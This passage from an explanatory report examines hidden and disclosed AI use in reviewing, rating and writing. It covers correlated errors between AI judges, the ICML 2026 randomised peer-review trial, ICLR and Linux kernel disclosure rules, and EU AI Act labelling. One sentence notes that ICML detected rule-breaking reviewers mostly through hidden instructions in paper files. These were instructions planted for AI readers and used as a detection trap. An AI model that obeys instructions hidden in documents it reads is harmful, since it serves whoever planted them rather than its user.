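| 0.2 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% |

Out of 100 errors, the city expects the head of department's check to cut the number that survive from 20 to 4. If the misses correlate at 0.5, the check cuts that number only to 12.

Measurements of AI models suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. The errors of leading models from the GPT, Claude and Grok families had an average correlation of 0.56. Switching to another company's model did little to reduce the correlation, since leading models from different companies averaged 0.42 and three Gemini models averaged 0.40 with one another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a higher correlation, 0.77, when three older models forecast the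 outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions.

Asking the same model twice is worse than asking two different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on numerical estimates had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 between different models. If two checks by the same model each missed 20% of errors, and their misses were as strongly correlated, both checks would miss the same 16 to 19 of every 100 errors.

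None of these studies tested a human reviewer who consults a model, and their tasks involved choosing, forecasting or estimating rather than finding faults in a report. A head of department who reads the report himself and then asks a model what he missed will share fewer of its errors than one who copies its assessment, and the model may well improve his review. The calculation applies most closely to people who let AI do the checking for them.

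Two people working without AI aren't fully independent either. As *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that programs written separately for the same task don't fail independently, and theorists traced this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. If reviewers' errors are similarly correlated, two people who each miss 20% of errors would together let through about 7%, rather than the 4% expected if they were independent. A fairer estimate of the harm is therefore an increase from about 7% to 12% of errors let through.

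Better models reduce the number of missed errors but can make a second approval more misleading. Dividing the joint miss rate by the rate expected from independent checks gives

1 + *r* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss the same error three times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If they each miss 8% and the correlation is 0.56, they do so more than seven times as often, though fewer than 5% of all errors get past both. Hossain and colleagues measured a ratio of 7.7 for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges, which were right 91% to 93% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

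A less similar model can provide a more independent check. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the smaller models chose wrongly about a third of the time, so a reviewer who relied on one would waste time on many false alarms.

Consulting many models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Agreement between models is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is correct, although it is worth looking up the law when they disagree.

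Going back to the source also catches errors that every model shares. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a satellite catalogue whose two supposedly separate checks used the same file of constants, so comparing them couldn't reveal a misread status code. A second pass through the data, which included reading the catalogue's own definitions, revealed the errors. The head of department would learn more by comparing ten figures in the report with the maintenance log than by asking another model to read the report.

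Reviewers have understandable reasons to use AI. Newman and colleagues found that developers used it to write review comments, understand changes and decide where to look, and many said it made their reviews better and faster. But using AI for review wasn't associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of work, and developers worried about relying on it too much. At the company they studied, this use was mostly open. When a reviewer hides it, whoever relies on the review won't know to ask which model the author and reviewer used, or to send the report to a third reader.

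An organisation can estimate the correlation between its reviewers' misses by planting known errors in sample work. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted errors, and 10 of those errors are the same, the joint miss rate is 10% and *r* is (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.38. Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests, and the planted errors should never reach anyone who might act on them.

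### Raters and survey respondents who use AI

Researchers and companies also pay people to provide judgments as data. Raters score answers, annotators label examples, and survey respondents describe what they think or do. If these people secretly ask a model, the results still look like human judgments, and nobody who later uses the data can tell which ones to remove.

Even research on AI-written code may be affected by hidden AI use. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out machine-assisted answers, because their survey was anonymous and had no attention checks or questions designed to catch automated responses. They point out that they didn't pay participants and that 225 of the 239 gave substantive answers to an open question. The lack of payment is somewhat reassuring, since nobody had money to gain by rushing. The substantive answers are less reassuring,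 because a model can write a thoughtful paragraph about code review more easily than a busy engineer can.

Secret AI use can shift the average. If a share *s* of raters pass on a model's answers, the result is

measured average = (1 − *s*) × human average + *s* × model average

In an experiment on the disclosure penalty, people judging for themselves might mark down work labelled as AI-assisted by 0.3 standard deviations. If 30% of the raters secretly use a model that ignores the label, the measured penalty falls to about 0.21, and the researchers need roughly twice as many raters to detect it. A model that marks down labelled work more than people do would raise the measured penalty instead. AI reviewers have tolerated disclosed assistance in research papers, but other models marked down a news article with an AI note, so researchers can't correct the average without knowing which models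 the raters used.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. For *n* raters with an average error correlation of *r*, the number of independent raters that would give an equally precise average is about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the main group of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference that a more careful test didn't support.

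The same formula applies to people who copy from models. If four of ten human raters secretly copy from leading models whose errors correlate at 0.56, and the other six err independently, the ten are equivalent to about six independent raters. If all ten copy, they are equivalent to fewer than two. Agreement between the raters would rise as the data got worse, which could mislead researchers, who often treat agreement as a sign of good data.

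Hidden AI use can also spoil the data that developers use to test AI. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and annotators who don't use AI answer all of them correctly. If 30% of the reference answers are copied from the model, it appears to be right on 86% of questions (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100%). The extra six points come from mistakes that annotators copied into the answer key. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that AI judges share, but this works only if the people who labelled those examples didn't consult the same models.

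These calculations show what hidden use could do, but none of the studies described here measured how many raters or respondents secretly consult AI. The closest evidence comes from Spiro, who looked for traces of AI in the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He checked whether the community's forecasts on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 moved towards AI models' predictions after the launch. They did, but no more than he would expect from forecasters learning more about the true outcome. The forecasts also didn't become more alike.

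Spiro's study is weak evidence that people weren't copying AI. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models were, so they had little reason to copy the models, and the site's median forecast would hardly move if a few did. Spiro also used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, and compared it with the predictions of later models that nobody could have consulted then. Paid raters in 2026, who use better models and often care less about the answer, could behave very differently.

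Spiro's results also suggest that researchers can't identify secret AI users just by looking for the mistakes that models make. Before ChatGPT existed, the forecasters' errors across five subjects followed much the same pattern as the models' (a correlation of 0.87, though from only five points). The models probably learned this pattern from human writing, so a respondent who answers like a model may be making a common human mistake.

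## Choosing between a ban, permission and required disclosure

An organisation that worries about hidden AI use can ban AI, permit some uses, or permit AI use and require people to disclose it. The best evidence on the first two options comes from academic peer review, where a large conference randomly assigned participants to one or the other.

### A ban and limited permission at ICML 2026

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers. One policy banned AI language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spell checkers. The other let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they had written. They couldn't use it to assess the paper, find strengths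 and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. Both policies made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, but neither called for disclosure of AI use.

The organisers let authors and reviewers state a preference first. For 29.4% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. The organisers randomly moved 10% of the remaining 16,877 papers to the ban and left the others under the permissive policy. About half of the reviewers were willing to follow either policy. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to limited permission, choosing only reviewers whose papers all allowed AI.

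The first randomisation compares papers:

| Outcome | Ban | Limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Only the difference in length, about 7%, is larger than chance would explain. The difference in acceptance has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points either way, so the trial rules out a large effect on decisions but not a smaller one that would change the outcome for a few hundred papers.

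Because reviewers were randomly assigned, 940 papers had reviews from both groups, which allowed a stricter comparison. On the same paper, reviewers allowed to use AI wrote about 5.5% more than those under the ban, and the two groups' scores and confidence were almost identical.

Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, also rated the reviews. They rated reviews of papers under the permissive policy slightly higher (*d* = 0.15), but adjusting for review length halved the difference, and it disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Of the reviewers who used AI, 76.2% said it improved their reviews, but the area chairs' ratings give little support for that belief. However, the ratings measured how good a review seemed, not how many of its criticisms were correct.

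### How far reviewers followed the rules

After the reviewing ended, 1,486 reviewers and chairs completed an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used AI, while 36.5% of those with limited permission said they had used it in at least one forbidden way.

These percentages cover different offences. Polishing a sentence with AI broke the ban but was allowed under the other policy, which forbade only uses that delegated judgment to AI. But because the ban covered every use, no more than 22.5% of the reviewers under it can have admitted to such uses. By reviewers' own accounts, then, the use that both policies were meant to prevent was more common under limited permission. The permission may not have caused the difference, since many reviewers had chosen their policy and those who disliked AI probably preferred the ban.

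The true rates are probably higher. Only about 7% of reviewers took part in the survey, and the conference's top-rated reviewers were overrepresented. The survey also excluded the 1% to 2% of all reviewers whose rule-breaking the conference had detected, mostly through hidden instructions in the papers' files.

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, the detector that other researchers had used on American newspapers. It classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written where AI was banned and 37.0% where it was allowed. If only 22.5% of reviewers under the ban had used AI, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about a third of the reviews written without AI. That seems far too many for a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of old opinion articles, although peer reviews are a different kind of text. It is more likely that many reviewers broke the ban and then either skipped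 the survey or didn't admit it.

Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the ban reduced the share of reviews in which Pangram detected AI text from 64.6% under permission to 51.8%, or by about a fifth. The survey suggests a much larger reduction, since 91.5% of reviewers with permission said they had used AI. Self-selection and false denials could account for part of the discrepancy. Undetectable AI use may account for another part, since two-thirds of the reviewers who used AI had used it to understand the paper, which leaves no trace in the wording of a review.

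How much the ban reduced AI use affects what the similar scores mean. If a policy works only by changing AI use, then

effect of the policy = change in the share of reviews involving AI × effect of AI on a review

Comparing reviews of the same paper suggests that the policy raised or lowered scores by no more than about 0.07 points. If the ban stopped AI use in 69% of reviews, as the survey suggests, AI can't have changed a typical score by much more than 0.1 points. If it stopped AI use in only 13%, as the detector suggests, AI could have changed scores by half a point without the trial revealing it. The trial is therefore good evidence that the choice between these policies made little difference to ICML's decisions, but much weaker evidence that AI makes little difference to a review.

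### Why people broke the rules, and what the ban hid

Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what was allowed. The permissive policy left much unclear. Under it, 40.7% of reviewers used AI to check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor forbade. Asking a model to explain a proof can help a reviewer understand the paper, but if the output also points out an error, it is part of evaluating the paper. Under the same policy, 22.8% had AI expand their notes into full text, which falls between polishing a review and writing one.

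A ban avoids most of these borderline cases, and many people obey bans. Of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used AI, 61.7% cited the policy. But people who obey a ban give up a benefit that people who ignore it keep, since 76.3% of reviewers who used AI said it had saved them time. One survey respondent complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others thought a complete ban was the only defensible rule, because any permitted use would gradually expand.

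A ban also makes it harder to find out what people who still use AI did with it. Suppose a reviewer asks a model whether a theorem holds and repeats its answer in the review. The area chair might want a second opinion on that theorem, but the reviewer can't mention the model without admitting they broke the ban.

The trial didn't measure openness, so it can't show how often this happened. The closest evidence is a survey of freelancers and their clients by Hwang and colleagues. Freelancers who saw a ban as a reason to keep quiet about AI were more willing to disclose it under policies that encouraged its use, but they were only predicting what they would do under a policy they had just read. There is also some sign that people hide AI use that nobody objects to. About 78% of clients said they would permit AI, while 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to use it. A difference of that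 size could be due to chance.

Without a rule, cautious people may avoid using AI while others go ahead. ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance on AI, and 46.9% of those surveyed had used it for their duties, close to the 50.5% of reviewers. Among the chairs who hadn't used AI and gave a reason, 30.5% mentioned policy, including doubts about whether AI was allowed.

### Encouraged and compulsory statements at ICLR

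A disclosure rule lets people use AI if they say what it did. The machine-learning conference ICLR tightened its rule between 2026 and 2027, and authors' statements before and after the change were very different.

ICLR's 2026 rule was stricter than authors' behaviour suggests. It required authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form, and their papers could be rejected if they didn't. But *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* reports that the rule only encouraged a separate section for the disclosure, and that 64% of submissions contained a statement. Of those statements, 96.5% mentioned editing and 16.1% mentioned code. An identical statement, that AI had improved the language and played no part in the research, appeared in 95 papers. It may have been true of all 95, but the authors evidently hadn't written it to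 describe their own work.

For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* made the section compulsory and listed the tasks that authors must report, such as refining hypotheses, designing experiments, helping with proofs and interpreting results. It only recommends reporting others, including drafting and editing. Some required and recommended tasks overlap. For example, authors must report AI that helped "implement methods", but reporting AI that wrote software code is only recommended.

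Leysen and colleagues sorted the statements in their sample of 160 submissions by the most that AI had done.

| Greatest AI involvement reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| Help with writing, literature search or figures | 61 |
| Help with code | 37 |
| Help with ideas, analysis, proofs or interpretation | 37 |
| Research work done largely by an agent | 24 |
| AI mentioned only as part of the paper's method | 1 |
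| No AI | 0 |

They assigned vague statements to the lowest level of AI involvement the wording allowed, so the table may understate what AI did. Even so, 38% of the papers reported AI involvement in the research itself, beyond help with writing or code. None of the 160 papers reported that its authors used no AI, so the share of all submissions reporting no AI use is probably below about 2%.

The comparison can't establish that the compulsory section caused the change. A year passed between the two rounds, during which AI agents improved and more researchers probably used them. The authors weren't all the same people. ICLR also introduced the list of tasks and a sample statement together with the requirement, so any of the three could have had an effect. The sample statement begins by saying that the authors used generative AI, which may have led some people who barely used it to report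 something. The two years were also studied by different teams, which classified statements differently. One team had a language model label more than 12,000 statements, while the other read 160 and recorded only the highest level in each.

A causal test would randomly assign authors at the same conference to an optional or a compulsory disclosure section, with the same list of tasks. ICML has shown that a conference can run such an experiment. An anonymous survey of both groups' AI use would also help, because a compulsory section could produce more statements without making them more truthful.

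Even without that test, there are good reasons to expect a disclosure requirement to help. People who stay silent because nobody asked would now be asked, and anyone who wants to hide AI use would have to write something false instead of leaving something out. Schilke and Reimann found the disclosure penalty even when disclosure was compulsory, but a requirement makes silence less of an advantage.

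Required disclosure can also be limited to important uses. For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning venue, asked authors to describe their use of AI in implementing their method if that use was an important part of the method. Authors therefore don't have to report that a model corrected their punctuation. But they decide for themselves what is important, and those who would rather not disclose will tend to count fewer uses as important.

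ICLR allows reviewers limited use of AI but requires them to disclose it. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses AI to generate or edit part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. A chair can then see whether AI improved the wording or supplied the opinion, which ICML's chairs couldn't do. Following the rule takes effort, and ICLR suggests that reviewers might as well skip the AI and submit their original text. The extra work may discourage AI use, but it also gives busy reviewers a new reason to conceal it.

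### Permission with a tag in the Linux kernel

Software projects face a similar choice when strangers send them code. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted code if a person takes responsibility for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), developers at a 2025 summit agreed that a human must be accountable for every change, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting document came out with version 7.0, and the developer who had pushed for it promised to write the rule down but not to enforce it.

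Linux kernel contributors already had to add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they had the right to submit their code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids AI agents from adding that line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line discloses that AI was used.

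Using both a signature and a tag separates two kinds of information that a single AI label would mix up. The signature identifies who will answer for the code, and the tag shows reviewers that a model helped write it. A contributor can't use the tag as an excuse for not understanding the code.

The tag has met more resistance than the signature. It originally named the agent and the model version, but in July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed simplifying it. He argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, asked other developers for their views on the change. He noted that at least one maintainer had been removing the tags before applying patches, which he thought seemed to undermine the whole policy, and asked whether a simpler tag would be enough to end the practice.

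The maintainer saw the tag before deleting it, so it could still have helped the review, but anyone who later looks for faults in AI-written code won't find a tag on those changes. The dispute over model names involves a similar trade-off. A reviewer reading one patch may not care which model wrote it, but someone tracing a model's recurring mistake through other patches would need the name. Even if contributors follow a disclosure rule, the record can disappear if the people who receive it don't think it is worth keeping.

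### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some organisations no longer have a free choice. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires deployers (the organisations or professionals using an AI system) to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Providers of AI systems must also put machine-readable marks on their systems' output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

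The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude text that stays within an organisation or goes only to a client from the duty to label. For example, a consultant's private advice on following the law needs no label. Public interest includes public services, health, safety and science, so a pump report would probably fall under the duty if the city put it on its website.

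Even then, the report needs no label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and it has undergone either human review or real editorial control. The Commission's guidelines set a fairly high standard for the review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar, giving cursory approval or having another AI system do the review doesn't count. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

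The exception spares careful publishers the disclosure penalty and directs warnings to unchecked text, which needs them most. But because labels can lower trust, a publisher has a reason to say that someone reviewed the text when that person only skimmed it, and readers can't easily tell the difference.

It also doesn't remove the need for disclosure inside the organisation. If the engineer conceals an agent's work and her head of department only skims the report, the city could publish it without a label, believing his approval was enough.

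A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the marking and labelling duties. The European Commission published the final version in June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate for showing compliance. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* reports that organisations can use a set of EU icons for their labels. Organisations that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act.

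### Which rule suits which work

No experiment has compared all of these rules in one workplace, so the choice depends partly on what the organisation wants from the work.

| Rule | Where it fits best | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Tests of a person's own ability, and work where the people affected insist on a human | Conditions in which people can't easily use AI unseen |
| Limited permission, no disclosure | Work where the permitted uses are minor and reviewers don't need to know about them | Clear examples on both sides of the line |
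| Permission with compulsory disclosure | Research, code and reports that reviewers can check differently once they know what AI did | A question everyone must answer, and reviewers who don't punish honest answers |
| Human review and responsibility, no public label | Published text that a competent person has checked in full | Enough time to check, and disclosure to the person checking |

The case for a ban is strongest when AI would defeat the purpose of the work. A written exam answered by a model can't measure what a student knows, even if the student discloses the model's use. Many ICML authors also wanted a person's independent opinion of their papers, and almost 30% of papers came with a demand for the ban. That preference is legitimate even though the ban made no measurable difference to scores. But ICML reviewers worked unsupervised on their own computers, and the conference caught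 a far smaller share of them breaking the ban than the share who admitted it in the survey. An organisation in that position should expect a ban to reduce AI use but not end it, and shouldn't claim that its reviews are free of AI.

Limited permission is more realistic where nearly everyone already uses AI for small tasks. Its weakness is the boundary between using AI for help and letting it judge, which ICML's reviewers often crossed or couldn't identify. A list of examples should help, and so would a lighter workload, since reviewers with too many papers to read will be tempted by whatever saves the most time. If the organisation can't tell whether people cross that boundary and would act differently if it knew, it should require disclosure as well.

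Compulsory disclosure seems the best default for work like the pump report. The city wants to know whether the pumps need replacing, not whether the engineer can write without help, and her head of department can use her disclosure to decide what to check. The evidence for compulsory disclosure is weaker than the evidence on bans, because it rests on ICLR's before-and-after comparison and on what people say they would do. Compulsory disclosure would also be the wrong choice if the head of department used her answers mainly to mark her down. In that case, the department should change who sees the disclosures before making them compulsory.

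One organisation can use several of these rules. The engineer's department could require disclosure in every report, forbid submitting readings that nobody took, and have a specialist check the facts in anything it publishes. If it also sets a written test for promotion, it could ban AI in the test and hold it in a supervised room.

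## Choosing what a disclosure says and who sees it

An organisation that requires disclosure still has to decide what people should write and who should read it. Both choices affect how useful a disclosure is to a reviewer and how much it harms the person who makes it. Researchers have tested the effects of wording far more than the effects of who reads the disclosure.

### What readers want and what authors write

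For *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary it was to disclose AI's part in 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). Participants rated each task under three conditions: a person did most of the work and checked the AI's output closely, the AI did most of the work and a person checked it loosely, or the person's part wasn't mentioned.

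The average rating was 2.95. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while writing or editing code scored 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Low human involvement raised ratings by 0.49 points and high involvement lowered them by 0.44. This 0.93-point difference is almost as large as the one between proposing hypotheses and finding literature, so readers seem to care nearly as much about how involved the person was as about the task. The survey can't show whether they care more about how much the person did or how closely they checked the work, because its descriptions combined the two.

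Authors mostly disclose something other than what the surveyed researchers wanted to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi had a language model classify 13,867 disclosure statements, 12,577 from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and the rest from papers accepted in 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. At EMNLP, 81.4% of statements mentioned editing the paper and 2.5% mentioned synthetic data. Much of that difference is probably innocent, since far more people polish text than generate data. The lack of statements about responsibility is harder to explain. Of the surveyed researchers, 71% expected authors to say that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 98% of EMNLP statements and 77% of ICLR statements didn't say so. Most of the researchers (62%) also wanted to know how a person had overseen the AI, but fewer than half wanted the name of the model.

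A declaration of responsibility proves little on its own, because authors can easily copy it from another paper. The same statement, including such a declaration, appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. An account of what the authors checked is harder to copy because it has to fit the work it describes.

Conference rules rarely ask for such an account. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had guidelines on disclosing AI use, most of them borrowed from one of four professional societies. None of the four societies specified what details a disclosure must contain. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest sorting tasks into three tiers by their average rating:

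| Tier | Average rating | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3.5 or more | Generating synthetic data, developing a theory, proposing hypotheses |
| Recommended | 2.5 to 3.5 | Designing experiments, translating a paper, cleaning data, writing code, drafting text |
| Optional | Below 2.5 | Editing for readability, finding literature, formatting references, suggesting a title |

The tiers are a good starting point, but they leave out how much a person was involved, which the survey found to be very important. By Mohapatra and Pruthi's estimates, disclosing AI-written code would score about 3.4 if a person barely supervised it and 2.5 if someone was closely involved. Both scores fall in the "recommended" tier, so an author could follow the rule without mentioning an AI-written script that nobody had tested. A simple fix would be to make disclosure mandatory whenever no person has checked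 the result of a task.

Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. They may have had stronger views than most people because they chose to take part. Mohapatra and Pruthi encourage other venues to repeat the survey and set their own tiers. An engineering department that does this should ask both the people who write reports and the people who review them, because writers and readers differ on what needs disclosing.

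### When nearly everyone ticks "yes"

A yes-or-no label tells a reviewer something only if some people answer "no". Information theory measures how much such a label tells on average, in bits:

*H* = −*u* log₂ *u* − (1 − *u*) log₂ (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of work labelled as involving AI. If half of all reports carry the label, it provides one bit of information. At 90% it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. In the sample of 160 ICLR 2027 papers that Leysen and colleagues read, none reported using no AI, so a yes-or-no label would have provided no information. Sorting the same papers by AI's largest role, from helping with writing to doing research as an agent, provides about 1.9 bits, nearly as much as two evenly split yes-or-no questions.

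Authors can still blur those levels. Most of the statements Leysen and colleagues read said AI had "assisted", and some said it had "helped" run experiments. They point out that "helped" could also describe a co-author who largely ran the experiments. "Assist with writing this paper" might mean correcting the grammar or contributing to its research. A form can reduce this problem with questions about what the AI wrote, ran, chose or suggested.

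Even a precise account of what the AI did leaves out how much its output was checked. Xexéo proposes a separate scale for checking, from E0 to E4, which could apply to a whole document or a single paragraph.

| Level | How people checked the text | The pump report at this level |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody reviewed it | The engineer sends on a model's chapter unread |
| E1 | Only software reviewed it | A grammar checker or a second model goes over the chapter |
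| E2 | A person reviewed some of it | She checks the cost figures but skips the background |
| E3 | A person reviewed all of it | She goes through every page |
| E4 | It went through several stages of review or an independent check | A second engineer also recalculates the costs from the maintenance log |

The scale is useful because it prevents an author from presenting a second model's approval as human review. But it mainly measures how much of the text someone reviewed, not how they checked it. An engineer at E2 who recalculates every cost may find more errors than one at E3 who reads the whole report without opening the maintenance log. The level therefore needs a short description of the method, such as "compared with the maintenance log".

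Xexéo's full scheme has six scales, which allow 18,750 combinations, and the three core scales alone allow 150. His article is a position paper whose worked example is the article itself, so nobody knows yet whether two people would code the same text the same way. For most reports, it is probably enough to say in plain words what the AI did in each important part, what a person checked there, and how.

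### A form that asks about each task

Fang and colleagues suggest giving writers more guidance as one way to encourage disclosure. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox tested an online form that does this in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026). Authors report how much AI contributed to each of six activities, including brainstorming, coding, analysis and drafting. They also report which tools they used, what data they gave those tools and what steps people took to review the output. The form then produces a statement that they can edit.

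Thirty-one academics each chose a paper they had co-written, wrote a disclosure for it unaided, and then used DAISY to generate another, which they could edit. The researchers checked each statement for six details: the tool, its version, where in the paper it was used, for what purpose, how much, and who was responsible for the content. The unaided statements gave an average of 1.90 details, compared with 4.42 in the generated statements and 4.19 in the edited ones. Only 16% of the unaided statements said where in the paper AI had been involved, compared with 81% of the generated ones.

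One participant's statements show why this is useful. Without the form, the participant mentioned only grammar edits and added, "All content was written and reviewed by the authors." After using the form, the participant reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and produced or revised several figures or tables. The earlier omission may not have been dishonest. In an experiment Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe, people often misremembered a week later whether an idea or sentence was their own or the AI's, especially when they and the AI had worked on the task together. People would probably give more accurate answers if they filled in the form while they worked.

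The study has several limits. Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. The lead author did the scoring. A more complete statement isn't necessarily more accurate. DAISY asks about human review, but none of the six scored details covers how a person checked the AI's output, so a statement could get full marks without the information a reviewer most needs.

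The extra detail didn't seem to make participants uneasy. On average, they rated their comfort with using the statement in a real paper at 6.68 out of 10 for the version they wrote unaided and 8.00 for the edited DAISY version, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifteen preferred the edited version, nine preferred their own and seven preferred the generated one. One found the generated text robotic, and another worried that reviewers could misread words like "few", so a form should let people change the wording.

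### Telling readers who are already guessing

Some readers, such as the machine-learning experts who rated abstracts for *LLM or Human?*, respond well to a clear account of AI involvement. About half of the 69 participants knew each abstract's origin. The rest had to guess and were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance.

The researchers measured trust on a scale from −2 to +2. For abstracts written by people, the estimated average was 0.38 among readers who guessed the origin and 0.78 among readers who were told it. For abstracts that a model had edited, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83. For fully generated ones, they hardly differed (0.51 and 0.54). Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust even in fully generated text, but they based this on whether each average differed from zero, not on whether the two differed from each other. The figures support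 a narrower conclusion, that knowing the origin mostly increased trust in abstracts a person had written.

In their comments, participants who guessed at an abstract's origin said they looked for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing, while those who knew the origin paid more attention to whether the abstract supported its claims with numbers. A clear disclosure might therefore let a reviewer concentrate on the content.

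The researchers asked the guessers how likely it was that a model had been involved, so the experiment compared disclosure with open suspicion. It didn't include readers to whom nobody had mentioned AI, and in the experiment with emails from "Alex", such readers gave the writer full credit. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, since all of them had used language models. Stating the AI's part clearly is therefore most likely to help an author whose readers know about AI and already suspect it was used.

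### One line or a paragraph

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared short and detailed notices on news articles. Participants first read four articles without a notice. One group then read eight with a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group's notice was a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers excluded six of the 40 participants because they hadn't noticed or read the notices in at least one session.

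| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers chose to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice significantly lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. Subscriptions fell furthest, to 22%, when that notice disclosed heavy AI use, but that was only 4 of 18 people. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed notice. Of the 11 who preferred one line, eight suggested a short notice that readers could expand for more detail.

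A publisher might conclude from this that one line is better, while a reviewer might prefer the detailed notice because more of the people who read it looked at the source. Many of them, though, said they did so out of interest in the topic. The longer notice also differed in content. It named more stages at which AI had been involved, and its address for reporting errors may have made readers think of errors. Everyone saw the articles without a notice first, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

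### Specific words and enthusiastic ones

In crowdfunding, more specific disclosures did better. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) studied Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new projects. Kickstarter began requiring AI disclosures in August 2023, and the study compared 35,832 projects from before and after the change. Funds raised by AI-related projects fell 39.8% relative to other projects, and the number of backers fell 23.9%.

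Those figures don't isolate the effect of disclosing. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by keywords. If such projects were as common after the change as in the whole sample, only about 39% of them included a disclosure. The public may also have been losing enthusiasm for AI projects in general.

Wang and Liang tested the wording of AI disclosures in four small randomised experiments with a total of 266 people. In each, participants read one of two versions of a project description that disclosed AI use, then rated how willing they were to fund the project from 1 to 7.

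| What differed between the versions | Willingness to fund |
|---|---|
| Vague or specific about how the project used AI | 3.2 or 4.8 |
| Impersonal or personal and candid | 2.7 or 4.3 |
| Moderate or very enthusiastic in tone | 4.6 or 3.2 |
| Limited or extensive AI involvement | 4.6 or 1.9 |

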